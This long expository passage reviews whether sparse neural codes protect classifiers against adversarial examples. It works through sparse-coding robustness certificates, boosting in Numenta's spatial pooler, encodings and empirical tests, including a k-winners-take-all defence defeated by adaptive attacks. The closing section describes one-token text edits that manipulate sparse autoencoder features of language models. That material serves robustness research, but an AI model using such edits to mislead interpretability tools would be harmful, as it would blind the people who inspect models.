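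This encoder places its changes between the classes, as the dilemma requires. But it depends on every class clustering around one typical input, and the pixels of monkey pictures do not cluster around a typical monkey. The encoder also needs a way to form its weights. *The self-organized learning of noisy environmental stimuli requires distinct phases of plasticity* examines how synapses could form such a structure when the stimuli they learn from are noisy.

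In *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) describe the conflict as one between discrimination, which requires different responses to similar inputs, and generalisation, which requires the same response to noisy versions of one input. They modelled neurons that combine several sources of information through random connections, and found that the sparseness of the activity controls the balance between them. A later study of monkeys, *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, likewise treats random mixing as a scheme that discriminates well but generalises poorly.

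A biological example is the fly's mushroom body, a brain region that stores memories of odours and has about 2,000 cells in its expanded layer. According to the review *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, an extreme code with one cell per odour would fail whenever that cell did not respond. Overlap between codes helps the fly recognise two encounters with the same odour, or two similar mixtures, as alike. The review also reports computational work in which responses varied more from trial to trial when fewer than 10 per cent of cells responded. Hawkins's 2 per cent is below that level, though the work concerns ordinary noise rather than an adversary.

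### Encoders that solve for the code

The results are better for encoders that choose the active units jointly, as in sparse coding. Each unit has a pattern called an atom, and the atoms together form a dictionary. The encoder searches for a weighted sum of a few atoms that reproduces the input. Once one atom has accounted for part of the input, similar atoms can add little and tend to stay inactive. The weights are graded, so these codes are sparse but not binary.

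In *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (2018), Romano, Aberdam and colleagues assumed that every clean input is such a sum, with at most k active atoms, and that a known linear readout classifies its code correctly. They then asked how large an input change the classifier can tolerate.

The answer depends on the dictionary's mutual coherence μ, the largest inner product (ignoring sign) between two different atoms of length 1. If μ is small, no atom can easily stand in for another. Rearranged, their condition for a two-label readout is

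length of the change < ½ × (Euclidean margin) × √(1 − (2k − 1)μ)

where the margin is measured in the space of codes. The proof is short. The encoder returns a code that reproduces the changed input to within ε, the length of the change, and the true code also reproduces it to within ε. The two reconstructions are therefore at most 2ε apart. A dictionary of low coherence cannot map two very different sparse codes to nearly the same point, so the codes must be close too, and a readout with a large enough margin gives them the same label.

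With four active atoms and a coherence of 0.05, no change shorter than 40 per cent of the margin can alter the label. This guarantee does not require the encoder to find the right set of active units, and Romano and colleagues point out that a slightly wrong set can still lead to the right label.

The running example does not satisfy the condition. When there are many more atoms than input values, some atoms must resemble each other, and the Welch bound sets a minimum on how much. For 10,000 atoms and 784 input values, μ is at least 0.034, which allows at most 15 active atoms. Allowing 200 active atoms would require about 9,400 input values, almost as many as there are atoms. The restriction is milder for the convolutional dictionaries that Romano and colleagues mainly study, in which each atom covers a small patch of the image. For these, k is the number of active atoms near any one place,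 so 200 atoms spread over a large picture might satisfy the condition.

Romano and colleagues also compared two ways to compute the code. Thresholding multiplies the input by the atoms, subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero, as an ordinary network layer does. Basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem that balances accurate reconstruction against the sum of the absolute weights. Thresholding has the weaker guarantee, partly because it performs worse when some active atoms have much smaller weights than others.

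They tested both on artificial signals with 100 values, four active atoms and a margin of 1. For basis pursuit, their formula guarantees that the label stays the same for any change of length up to 1/30, about 1 per cent of a typical signal's length. The classifiers withstood larger attacks than the theory guaranteed. With 150 atoms instead of 40, coherence was too high for the theory to guarantee anything for thresholding, which also did visibly worse than basis pursuit in practice.

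In a network with several such layers, the upper bound on the error grows quickly. For basis pursuit, the bound grows at every layer by a factor of 7.5 times the square root of the number of active atoms in a patch. With four active atoms, the factor is 15 per layer, or 3,375 after three layers.

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the basis-pursuit networks were consistently more robust than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. As Romano and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems do not cover this result, because nobody knows the true dictionary of natural images and each network learned its own. The attack was also mild, a single step along the sign of the gradient, so the comparison gives little evidence about robustness to a more persistent adversary.

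### The encoder gap

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, replaced the assumption about how the data arise with a quantity that one can measure on each image. Their encoder picks the code z that minimises

½ ‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in z)

where x is the input, D the dictionary and λ a penalty for activity. This method is called the Lasso. At the solution, every active atom has an inner product of exactly λ, ignoring sign, with the part of the input that the code has left unexplained. An inactive atom has an inner product of at most λ, and the difference from λ measures how far the atom is from becoming active.

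The encoder gap τₛ is the smallest such difference after setting aside the s atoms closest to activation. Suppose λ is 0.2 and five atoms have inner products of 0.20, 0.20, 0.19, 0.12 and 0.05. Their differences from λ are 0, 0, 0.01, 0.08 and 0.15. With s = 2, the gap is 0.01 because the third atom is close to activation. With s = 3, that atom is set aside and the gap is 0.08.

The theorem guarantees that no change of length ν or less alters the label, provided that

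ν ≤ τₛ / 2  and  ν ≤ ρₓ × √(1 − ηₛ) / c

Here ρₓ is the difference between the chosen label's score and the highest score among the other labels, and c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two labels. The constant ηₛ, which must be below 1, limits how much the dictionary can stretch or shrink the squared length of a code with s active atoms. Because ηₛ is usually too hard to compute, Sulam and colleagues replace it with an upper bound based on the inner products between atoms.

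The first condition keeps all but s atoms inactive, even after the change. The second keeps the remaining movement of the code too small to cross the readout's boundary. Setting aside more atoms widens the gap but increases ηₛ, so one can try several values of s for an image and keep the best guarantee.

Under the first condition, the code moves by at most ν / √(1 − ηₛ). This bound is proportional to the change in the input, whereas the random encoder's code moves in proportion to the square root of that change. The difference arises because Lasso units have graded values. A Lasso unit that becomes active starts at zero and grows gradually, while a binary unit jumps to one. In the random encoder, a change of 1.4 per cent of the input's length moves the binary code by 17 per cent of its own length. Ahmad and Scheinkman's top-k layers also have graded values, but a newly selected unit keeps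 its full drive, so its value still jumps.

Sulam and colleagues first checked the certificate on artificial data, where repeated gradient attacks within the certified distance never changed a label. For MNIST they trained a dictionary of 256 atoms and tested 200 images. The gap cannot exceed λ, so the certified change cannot be longer than λ/2. For inputs of length at most 1, this limit is 0.1 for their model with λ = 0.2 and 0.15 for the one with λ = 0.3. The certified change is smaller for an image with a small gap or a small margin. A change as long as either limit, chosen without regard to the weights, would replace roughly 20 to 30 of the 200 active units in the random encoder.

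The share of images both classified correctly and certified was comparable to that of randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and takes the most common answer. Randomised smoothing works for any classifier, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and needs much more computation. The sparse-coding certificate is deterministic and takes little computation, using only the clean image.

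A larger λ makes the code sparser and allows a wider gap, so a sparser code can be more stable here, the opposite of what happens in the random encoder. But the sparser code also describes the input more crudely, which can lower accuracy.

Sulam and colleagues also derived a bound on how much worse the classifier can do under attack on new images than on its training images. Its main term grows with √((d + 1)p/m), for d input values, p atoms and m training images. With MNIST's 784 pixels and 60,000 training images, and 256 atoms, that root is already 1.8, so the bound is uninformative for a loss between zero and one. The certificate for an individual image does not depend on this bound.

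Neither certificate uses the overlap between the codes of different classes. Sparsity helps because the dictionary has to be well conditioned only on small groups of atoms. The protection comes from the gap and the readout's margin, which both depend on training.

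## How random are the codes that learning produces?

Training rarely makes all codes equally likely. A learned encoder tends to use some units far more than others, and it is designed to give similar inputs similar codes. Uneven use barely reduces the distance between typical codes, but it badly weakens small detectors. Similarity of meaning is a bigger problem for Hawkins's argument, because it can put the codes for items from different classes close together.

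Ahmad and Scheinkman acknowledge that their false-match formula describes an ideal case, and that error rates rise as the codes become less uniform. In their extreme example, a network that mostly sees ten inputs has an error rate of around 10 per cent.

### When some units do most of the work

Suppose unit i is active in a share pᵢ of all codes. It is then active in both of two independently drawn codes with probability pᵢ², and adding this up over all units gives the mean overlap:

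mean overlap = Σpᵢ² = (w²/n) × (1 + v²)

Here v is the standard deviation of the pᵢ divided by their mean. If all units are equally active, v is zero and the formula reduces to the w²/n of uniform random codes. Any inequality in activity raises the mean overlap above that value.

In the running example, half the activity might fall on 500 of the 10,000 units. Each of these busy units is then active in 20 per cent of codes, and each of the other 9,500 in about 1 per cent. The busy units contribute 500 × 0.2² = 20 to the mean overlap and the rest contribute about 1, so the mean rises from 4 to about 21.

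| Share of activity on the busiest 500 units | Mean overlap | Evenly used units that would give the same mean | Flips to the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (even use) | 4 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 25% | 7.4 | 5,400 | 193 |
| 50% | 21 | 1,900 | 179 |
| 75% | 45 | 880 | 155 |
| 100% | 80 | 500 | 120 |

Uneven use of units does little harm to a readout that compares whole codes. When 500 units carry half the activity, codes overlap as much as they would with 1,900 evenly used units, yet an adversary still needs 179 flips, compared with 196 under even use. If each code takes exactly 100 of its active units from the busy group, the nearest of a million other codes shares about 40 units with a given code, up from 16, and the adversary needs 81 swaps instead of 93.

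Uneven use makes false matches much more likely in small detectors. When all units are used equally often, a detector with 24 stored units and a threshold of 12 gives a false match about 6 times in 10^15. If 12 of its stored units belong to the busy group, the rate is roughly eight million times higher, at about 5 in 100 million. If all 24 do, the rate is about 1 in 1,400.

### When units are active together

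The formula for the mean overlap holds whether or not units tend to be active together. Such correlations do change the spread of the overlap, and so affect how often two unrelated codes happen to be very similar.

As an extreme case, suppose the 10,000 units form 500 groups of 20, and all the units in a group are always active together. A code with 200 active units then has ten active groups. The mean overlap is still 4, but the standard deviation rises from 2 to 8.8. This is equivalent to the earlier code with ten of 500 units active, except that each shared unit counts as 20. A random code shares 20 or more units with a given one whenever the two have an active group in common, so the chance of this rises from 2.8 × 10^-9 to 18 per cent.

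The nearest of a million codes probably shares 80 units with a given code, and the closest pair shares 140. An adversary who can set single units needs 60 swaps to reach a tie in the first case and 30 in the second. Each unit in this example is still active in exactly 2 per cent of codes, so counting how often each unit is active would not reveal the problem.

### Boosting

Uneven use of units can reinforce itself during training. Ahmad and Scheinkman found that a few units may dominate at the start and then, because they keep winning, learn to respond to a large share of inputs. They counter this with boosting, which favors recently inactive units in top-k selection.

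The rule tracks each unit's duty cycle dᵢ, a running average of how often the unit is among the k winners. The layer follows these steps for every input.

1. It computes each unit's drive as usual.
2. It computes a boost coefficient bᵢ = e^(β(a − dᵢ)), where a is the target duty cycle k/n and β, the boost factor, sets the strength of the effect.
3. It multiplies each drive by its coefficient and selects the k largest products.
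4. It outputs the original, unboosted drives of the winners and sets all other units to zero.
5. It updates the duty cycles: the new dᵢ is (1 − α) times the old one, plus α if the unit won. The constant α sets how quickly old activity stops counting.

A unit with a duty cycle equal to the target has a coefficient of 1. Ahmad and Scheinkman set β to 1.0 or 1.5. In the running example, where the target is 0.02, a β of 1.5 raises the drive of a unit that never wins by 3 per cent and cuts that of a unit that wins 20 per cent of the time by 24 per cent. The coefficient holds back busy units but does little to help silent ones. If a silent unit's drive is negative, the coefficient lowers it further, because multiplying a negative number by more than 1 makes it more negative.

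Convolutional layers apply the same filter at every position of an image, and the rule keeps one duty cycle per filter. Boosting therefore evens out how often each filter is used, but not how often each position is used.

Boosting also ignores correlations between units. The groups of 20 would pass its test perfectly, since every unit in them already meets the target.

### Measurements on the spatial pooler

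The boosting rule comes from the spatial pooler, a component of hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), Numenta's model of the neocortex. The spatial pooler turns any binary input into a sparse binary code. Its units are "mini-columns", each representing a small column of neurons that receive the same input. A mini-column's drive is the number of active inputs connected to it, multiplied by its boost coefficient. Mini-columns compete on drive, and about 2 per cent become active.

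The winners then learn by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens their connections to active inputs and weakens those to inactive ones. Ahmad and Hawkins had noted in 2015 that this learning widens the gap in drive between winners and losers. The random encoder was so sensitive to small changes because many of its units sat close to the selection threshold, and widening the gap deals with this problem.

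Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2017), in *The HTM Spatial Pooler*, measured how learning and boosting affect the codes. They repeatedly presented the same 100 random patterns, each with between 2 and 20 per cent of its inputs active, to a pooler of 1,024 mini-columns. They used entropy to measure how evenly activity was spread across the mini-columns. Entropy is highest when all of them are active equally often.

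| | Before learning | After learning | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, bits per mini-column | 0.1221 | 0.1320 | 0.1345 |
| Noise robustness index | 0.254 | 0.652 | 1 |

Before learning, about 30 per cent of the mini-columns did not respond to any of the 100 patterns. Afterwards, nearly every one was active about 2 per cent of the time. Yet the entropy before learning was already 91 per cent of its maximum, so a small difference in entropy can accompany a large difference in how the mini-columns are used.

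To compute the noise index, Cui and colleagues moved a growing share of each pattern's active inputs to random new positions and recorded what share of the winning mini-columns stayed the same. The index is the average of that second share over noise levels from 0 to 100 per cent. After 40 passes through the patterns, moving 40 per cent of the active inputs did not change the output.

Cui and colleagues credit this improvement to Hebbian learning, not to boosting. Stability and even use of the mini-columns are therefore separate results of the same training. The noise was random, and the pooler had processed the underlying patterns many times. When they switched to a completely different set of patterns, both measures dropped sharply and recovered only with further training. The pooler also forgot the old patterns, because boosting made it use all the mini-columns for the new ones.

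The boosting in these experiments was much stronger than in Ahmad and Scheinkman's networks. Cui and colleagues set β to 100 and compared each mini-column's activity with the average of its neighbours. When that average is a typical 2 per cent, boosting multiplies the drive of a silent mini-column by 7.4 and divides the drive of one that is active 20 per cent of the time by more than 60 million.

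They also tested the pooler as part of a system that predicted the number of taxi passengers in New York every half hour. With learning but no boosting, the system did about as well as with a fixed random pooler, and many mini-columns stayed idle. Predictions were best with both learning and boosting. This suggests that using the mini-columns evenly has practical value, but the task did not involve classification or an adversary.

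### Overlap as similarity of meaning

Numenta's engineers want some codes to be close together. Purdy (2016), in *Encoding Data for HTM Systems*, writes that each bit of a sparse code carries some meaning, so two codes that share more than a few active bits have similar meanings. An encoder should therefore give similar inputs highly overlapping codes. *Enhancing Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory with Hardware-Accelerated Reflex Memory* (2025) repeats this view and uses the similarity of two codes to measure how closely their inputs are related.

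The calculations for random codes are still useful because they show when an overlap is too large to be a coincidence. If all units are used equally often, an overlap of 20 is strong evidence of a shared meaning. If 500 units carry half the activity, the same overlap is almost no evidence, because about two thirds of pairs of unrelated codes overlap that much.

Giving similar inputs similar codes can both help and hurt a classifier. Two pictures of monkeys should have similar codes, which helps the readout to generalise. But a handwritten 4 can look like a 9, and if an encoder represents their common strokes with the same units, their codes will overlap too. At an overlap of 120 out of 200, an adversary who can set units directly needs only 40 swaps to reach a tie, and at 160 only 20. Hawkins's figure of 100 cells is the distance between unrelated items, but an adversary who will accept any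 error will start from a 4 that already resembles a 9.

### Encodings that follow meaning, and some that do not

In *Beyond the Hamming Cliff* (October 2026), Davies, Aitsam and colleagues compare eight ways of writing the values 0 to 255 as binary codes. In standard binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so these neighbouring values differ in all eight bits. They call such a jump a Hamming cliff.

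Gray code removes the cliff by making neighbouring values always differ in one bit, but it also puts 0 and 255 one bit apart. A thermometer code writes the value v as v ones followed by zeros, so the Hamming distance between two values equals their difference. A Johnson code does the same for values arranged in a circle. The hybrids that Davies and colleagues propose use a thermometer or Johnson code for the rough size of a value and a Gray code for the details.

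They first calculated the rank correlation between Hamming distance and difference in value over all pairs of values. This correlation is 1 if a larger difference in value always comes with a larger Hamming distance. They then trained a network of artificial spiking neurons on single values, using SpiNNaker, a computer designed for such networks. The network's one output neuron either accepted or rejected each value. After training the network on the value 240, they doubled all its connection strengths from the minimum needed to recognise 240 and checked which other values it accepted.

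| Encoding | Bits | Rank correlation | Values accepted around 240 | Separate runs of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | 255 | 1.000 | 80 | 1 |
| Johnson | 128 | 1.000 | 65 | 1 |
| Thermometer–Gray hybrid, blocks of 8 | 34 | 0.990 | 68 | 5 |
| Gray | 8 | 0.374 | 37 | 22 |
| Standard binary | 8 | 0.323 | 37 | 21 |

The network accepted codes within a certain Hamming distance of the trained one. With connections m times as strong as the minimum and a code of W bits, it should accept every code within (W/2) × (1 − 1/m) bit flips, rounded down. This prediction gave the exact number of accepted values in 238 of 256 conditions and was off by at most one bit in the others. Whether the accepted values are close to the trained value depends on the encoding. They form one continuous range under the thermometer code but are scattered under Gray and standard binary.

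Davies and colleagues used no dataset and only one output neuron, so they did not measure overlap between classes. Their codes are also not sparse. For each bit, one input neuron fires if the bit is 1 and another fires if it is 0, so half the input neurons fire for every value. But their results show a drawback of giving similar values similar codes. If a classifier has to separate values below 128 from the rest, the thermometer code places 127 and 128 only one bit flip apart, even though it uses 255 bits.

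The same happens with a sparse encoding that the paper mentions only for comparison. It represents each value as a block of k neighbouring active units, which slides along as the value grows. With 200 active units, values at least 200 steps apart share no units, as in Hawkins's picture. Values ten steps apart share 190, so five swaps are enough for a tie. The code separates distant values well but gives almost no protection at a boundary between neighbouring ones.

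### Can a learned code be both even and meaningful?

Ramos and colleagues, whose *Binary Sparse Codes* also dates from October 2026, tested whether an encoder can use its units evenly and still preserve similarity. They trained encoders on 1,000 MNIST digits and gave every code 1,024 units with 16 active. Four kinds of encoder took part:

- Dictionary learning is sparse coding with learned atoms, followed by top-k selection to make the code binary.
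- A Gumbel autoencoder learns by reconstructing the image from its code, with a penalty for uneven use.
- Competitive Sparse Codes divide the units into 16 groups, each assigned to one patch of the image. The unit that best matches the patch wins and learns from it, with no error signal from the rest of the network.
- Random projections use fixed random weights and learn nothing.

Their entropy measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly even use. Uneven use can lower the score only slightly. The code with half its activity on 500 of 10,000 units would score 0.91, even though its mean overlap is five times what it would be with even use.

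One measure of how well classes stay apart is the average overlap between images of the same digit minus the average overlap between images of different digits, divided by 16. Averaging over all the other digits can hide one pair that overlaps heavily, so a stricter measure subtracts only the overlap with the digit that overlaps most. Suppose two 4s share eight units on average, a 4 and a 9 share seven, and a 4 shares one with every other digit. The 4s then score 0.40 on the first measure but only 0.06 on the stricter one.

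The Gumbel autoencoder typically scored highest on both class measures, but its best results came from settings that allowed uneven use. Competitive Sparse Codes were the only method to exceed an entropy of 0.9 while keeping meaningful separation between classes. When their patches were concentrated near the centre of the image, a code's nearest neighbours were also more often the same digit than the nearest neighbours in the original pixels. Dictionary learning did worst at preserving similarity, probably because converting its graded codes to binary discarded much of what it had learned.

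Part of this trade-off follows from arithmetic. If all 1,024 units are equally active, the average overlap over all pairs of images is 16²/1,024, or 0.25 units. With ten equally common digits, about one pair in ten shows the same digit. So even if images of different digits shared no active units, two images of the same digit could share at most 2.5 of their 16 active units on average. An even code therefore cannot score above 0.16 on the lenient measure, where the maximum is otherwise 1. The conflict would disappear with 64 or more equally common classes, because each class could then have its own set of 16 units.

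More even use did not worsen every measure. For most methods, codes with higher entropy were better at placing images of the same digit next to each other. Ramos and colleagues regard combining evenness with similarity as an open problem, and note that they used only one simple dataset. They also calculated all their scores on the training images.

Even the strict class measure compares averages over whole classes. A digit that is well separated from every other digit on average can still include a few untidy examples whose codes are close to another class, and an adversary would start with those.

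## What happened when sparse networks were tested?

Sparse networks have handled random noise in their inputs better than dense ones. They have done much worse against deliberate attacks, one of which cut the accuracy of a sparse image classifier to zero. Most of these tests measured only accuracy, so they cannot show directly whether the networks' codes stayed far apart.

### Random noise

In 2019, Ahmad and Scheinkman tested Numenta's argument on convolutional networks. Each network had one or two convolutional layers, a hidden layer of ordinary units and a linear readout. In the sparse versions, every layer before the readout used top-k selection, and each hidden unit received only 30 per cent of the possible connections. The dense versions used ReLU, a standard function that sets negative values to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

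The task was to recognise MNIST digits after noise had turned random pixels nearly white. The eleven noise levels ranged from no altered pixels to half the pixels altered. The noise score is the total number of correct answers across all levels, so with 10,000 test images it can reach 110,000. The scores are averages over ten training runs.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Noise score | Average accuracy over all levels |
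|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one convolutional layer | 99.14% | 74,569 | 68% |
| Dense, two convolutional layers | 99.31% | 97,040 | 88% |
| Sparse, one convolutional layer | 98.41% | 100,306 | 91% |
| Sparse, two convolutional layers | 99.09% | 103,764 | 94% |

The sparse networks were slightly worse on clean images and clearly better on noisy ones. Adding a second convolutional layer also helped, raising the dense network's score by 22,471, more than three times what the two-layer network gained from being sparse. The sparse two-layer network also had more filters in its second layer than the dense one, 64 compared with 30.

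A second experiment gives a fairer comparison because its dense and sparse networks had layers of the same size. They classified the spoken digits "zero" to "nine" from Google Speech Commands, a set of one-second recordings, with up to 50 per cent white noise mixed in. The sparse network scored 11,233, 29 per cent higher than the dense network's 8,730, although their accuracy on clean recordings was nearly equal. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units and is generally thought to improve robustness, lowered the dense network's score to 7,681. An even sparser network scored 10,752, which is not clearly different from the first sparse network's score given the variation between training runs.

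The codes in these networks were much smaller and denser than Hawkins's. The sparse hidden layers had between 150 and 1,500 units, with 7 to 33 per cent of them active during training. For testing, Ahmad and Scheinkman raised the number of active units by half because this slightly improved accuracy, which gave about 150 active units out of 700 in the two-layer digit network. Two random codes of that size share about 32 active units, or a fifth of each code's active units, compared with a fiftieth in Hawkins's example. An adversary who could set units directly would need 59 swaps to reach a tie between the two codes.

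The noise tests, however, used much larger changes than adversarial tests usually allow. The lowest noise level above zero altered 5 per cent of the pixels, which changes a typical digit by about 46 per cent of its length as a vector. In the random encoder with 200 of 10,000 units active, this would replace about 80 of the active units, and the highest noise level would replace about 160. A change of 8/255 per pixel, made without regard to the weights, would replace about 12.

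Ahmad and Scheinkman ran no adversarial attack, although adversarial examples were the problem Hawkins hoped to solve. They measured accuracy but not how many units the noise replaced. Their results support the claim that sparse networks can tolerate random corruption, but do not show whether the distance between codes is the reason.

### Sparse activity and sparse weights

A network can be sparse in its activity, with few units active at a time, or in its weights, with few connections per unit. The overlap argument is about sparse activity. The networks in these tests were sparse in both ways, so Ahmad and Scheinkman changed parts of the sparse two-layer digit network to see which mattered.

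| Hidden layer of the sparse two-layer network | Accuracy on clean images | Noise score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse activity, sparse weights (original) | 99.09% | 103,764 |
| Sparse activity, all connections present | 98.2% | 100,322 |
| All units allowed to be active, all connections present | 98.89% | 102,328 |
| All units allowed to be active, sparse weights | 98.92% | 70,566 |

Making the sparse network's hidden layer fully dense lowered the score by only 1,436 points. Most of the advantage over the dense network must therefore have come from the convolutional layers, either from their sparse activity or from their extra filters. In the reverse test, giving the dense network a sparse hidden layer while keeping its convolutional layers raised its score from 97,040 to 100,318, about half the gain from making the whole network sparse.

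Sparse weights helped only when combined with sparse activity. The network with sparse weights but without sparse activity had the lowest score, below the one-layer dense network. Ahmad and Scheinkman conclude that introducing sparsity at any level has a clear benefit, though they acknowledge this exception when they describe the individual results.

The distinction also matters for research on pruning, which removes connections from a network. Ahmad and Scheinkman cite a 2018 theoretical result by Yiwen Guo and colleagues that simple sparse linear networks may be more robust to adversarial attacks. If a network is robust because it has few connections, its robustness is not evidence that sparse codes are hard to confuse.

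### A defence based on instability

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed top-k selection as a defence against deliberate attacks. They replaced ReLU with it throughout standard image networks, keeping 10 or 20 per cent of each layer's outputs.

Many attacks rely on the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the network's error most quickly. An attack takes a small step in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats. With top-k selection, the output jumps whenever one unit replaces another among the winners. The gradient is undefined at the jump, and the gradient just beside it does not reflect the jump.

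Hawkins expected a small change to leave most of the active units in place, but Xiao and colleagues wanted even a tiny change to rearrange them, so that an attacker could not find an input that causes an error. They describe their aim as a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated".

Their main theorem concerns a layer with random weights, m inputs and l units, of which a share γ is active. Making an input brighter or dimmer overall does not change which units win, so the theorem counts only the part of a change that is perpendicular to the input. Let β be the squared length of that part, divided by the squared length of the input. If

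l ≥ C × (m / (γβ)) × log(m / (γβ))

for some constant C, then with a probability of at least 1 − 2^−m, every change of size β or larger produces a different set of active units. Apart from the logarithm, doubling the number of units halves the β at which this is guaranteed, and so reduces the length of the change by a factor of about 1.4.

The random encoder analysed earlier behaves the same way. With 200 of 10,000 units active, rotating the input by 0.3 degrees replaces one active unit on average. The theorem is stronger because it covers every direction of change at once, but it guarantees only that at least one unit changes.

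A single replacement can still have a large effect. At the moment one unit replaces another, both have the same drive. The next layer loses one unit's contribution and gains the other's, so its input jumps by that drive times the difference between their outgoing weights. With fewer winners, the drive needed to win is higher and the jumps are larger, but the theorem also implies that they are less frequent.

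In experiments, reducing the share of active units to about 10 per cent improved resistance to attack. Below that, accuracy fell sharply on both clean and attacked images. Hawkins's figure of 2 per cent is well below this level.

### No shared units, but a margin of one

Xiao and colleagues use a second theorem to explain why training works even though the network's output changes so abruptly. For a fixed number of winners and a wide enough layer, any two training inputs that are not too similar activate entirely different units, so training can adjust the answer for one input without disturbing the others. In real networks, they say, the active sets are only weakly correlated, rather than fully separate.

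This is the most extreme form of Hawkins's picture, with no overlap. A related proof in the same paper gives another example of well-separated codes with a narrow margin. It shows that such a layer can fit any labels by giving one active unit for each training input the entire weight for that input's label and setting all other weights to zero. Turning off that unit removes the whole output for the input, even though the input's code shares no units with any other.

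The proof shows only that such a readout exists, and training may well find one that spreads its weights more widely.

### An attack designed for the defence

Xiao and colleagues tested their defence against several standard attacks that had full access to the network. For each network, they reported the accuracy under the most successful attack. They also combined the defence with adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images that an attack generates during training.

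The defence looked promising until Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested it with an attack designed specifically for it (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). The table gives results for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Attackers could change each pixel by up to about 8/255 of its full range.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Under attacks by Xiao and colleagues | Under the attack by Tramèr and colleagues |
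|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Top 10% active, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | not tested |
| Top 10% active, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The earlier attacks had failed because the gradients they followed were valid only extremely close to each image. The defence made adversarial examples harder to find with standard methods but did not remove them.

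Adding top-k selection to an adversarially trained network removed almost all the protection that the training had provided. Without top-k selection, such a network classified 43.6 per cent of the attacked images correctly in the original tests. Tramèr and colleagues had seen the same loss of protection with other defences. Adversarial training needs an attack that reliably finds errors, and if the defence makes that attack fail, the network does not learn to resist a stronger one.

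Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences and defeated all of them, even though nearly all had been tested with attacks adapted to the defence. They allow that some versions of the underlying ideas might improve robustness, but they think anyone who claims this should support it by testing that version against a strong attack tailored to it.

These networks were large enough for the counting argument to apply. The last convolutional layers of the standard CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 have 8,192 outputs. Keeping the top 10 per cent leaves 819 active, and two random codes of that kind share about 82 active units. An adversary who could set units directly would need 369 swaps to reach a tie, compared with 98 in Hawkins's example. The early layers have 65,536 outputs, where a tie would take nearly 3,000 swaps. Yet small changes to the pixels made the classifier fail on every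 test image.

Neither study counted how many units the attack changed, so the accuracies don't show why it succeeded. It could have changed hundreds of units, in which case the encoder was too sensitive, or a few units that the readout relied on heavily, in which case the margin was too narrow.

### An attacker who cannot see the weights

Top-k selection might still help against an attacker who cannot inspect the network, even if one with full access can defeat it. Such an attacker can train a substitute network, find images that fool it and try them on the target. In a simple test of this kind by Xiao and colleagues, with ordinary training, the top-k network classified 62.6 per cent of the transferred CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 18.9 per cent for the ReLU network.

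*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested a more capable attacker, who could also query the defended network and train the substitute to reproduce its outputs. The attacker's share of the original training data varied from 1 to 100 per cent. The tests used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and compared every defence with an undefended network under the same attacks.

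In almost all cases, the top-k network did about as well as the undefended one or slightly worse. Mahmood and colleagues attribute its slightly lower results on CIFAR-10 to a software difference that also reduced its accuracy on clean images. The lack of any clear benefit is evidence against top-k selection, but the small deficit is not, given this explanation. This study and the other tests of the defence measured accuracy, not changes in which units were active.

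### Output codes chosen to be far apart

Both studies also tested a defence that Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami proposed in 2019, which relies directly on Hamming distance. The network has a set of outputs that together should form a codeword for the class, instead of one output per class. The codewords are far apart, which is meant to force an attacker to make larger changes. The defence does not depend on sparsity, but attacking it is a way to test whether distance between codes makes a classifier robust.

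Tramèr and colleagues got around this defence too. In the tests by Mahmood and colleagues, it did worse than the undefended network on CIFAR-10 against every attacker except the weakest, who had only 1 per cent of the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, it was on average 6.8 percentage points more accurate than the undefended network.

The distance between codewords does not limit how many outputs a single change to the picture can flip. Verma and Swami tried to make the outputs less correlated by training an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined. Their modest results suggest this was not enough. Hawkins's argument has the same gap, because the distance between sparse codes does not limit how many bits the encoder flips when its input changes.

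### Sparse features in language models

Language models now provide another test, because researchers often use sparse autoencoders to interpret them. A sparse autoencoder turns a model's dense internal activations into a much longer vector in which few units are active, then reconstructs the original activations from it. Ideally, each unit stands for a concept that a person can recognise. The units have graded values, but recording only which ones are active gives a sparse binary code.

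Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the overlap of these codes directly. They took the set of most active units in each of two codes, counted the units that appeared in both sets, and divided that count by the size of each set.

The tests covered two kinds of failure. In one, a small change to a text produces a very different code. In the other, a slightly changed text gets a code much like that of an unrelated text. In other tests, the attacker tried to switch single chosen units on or off. In every case, the attacker could only replace one token (a word or piece of a word) in the text or add one at the end.

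The tests covered three open models (Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B) and four sets of short texts. One set paired harmful instructions with harmless ones, and another paired business news with sports news. For each combination of model, autoencoder and text set, Li and colleagues selected 200 pairs of unrelated texts. They found that changing one token could manipulate the codes in most scenarios. In one example, such a change doubled the overlap between two unrelated texts.

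Replacing one token in a news item of five to ten tokens can change its meaning, and a different code might then be correct. Li and colleagues' assumption that such an edit changes the meaning only slightly is therefore doubtful. But they also found that the attacks did not notably affect the language model's own activations, so the sparse codes changed much more than the dense activations from which they were computed. The random encoder amplified small changes in a similar way.

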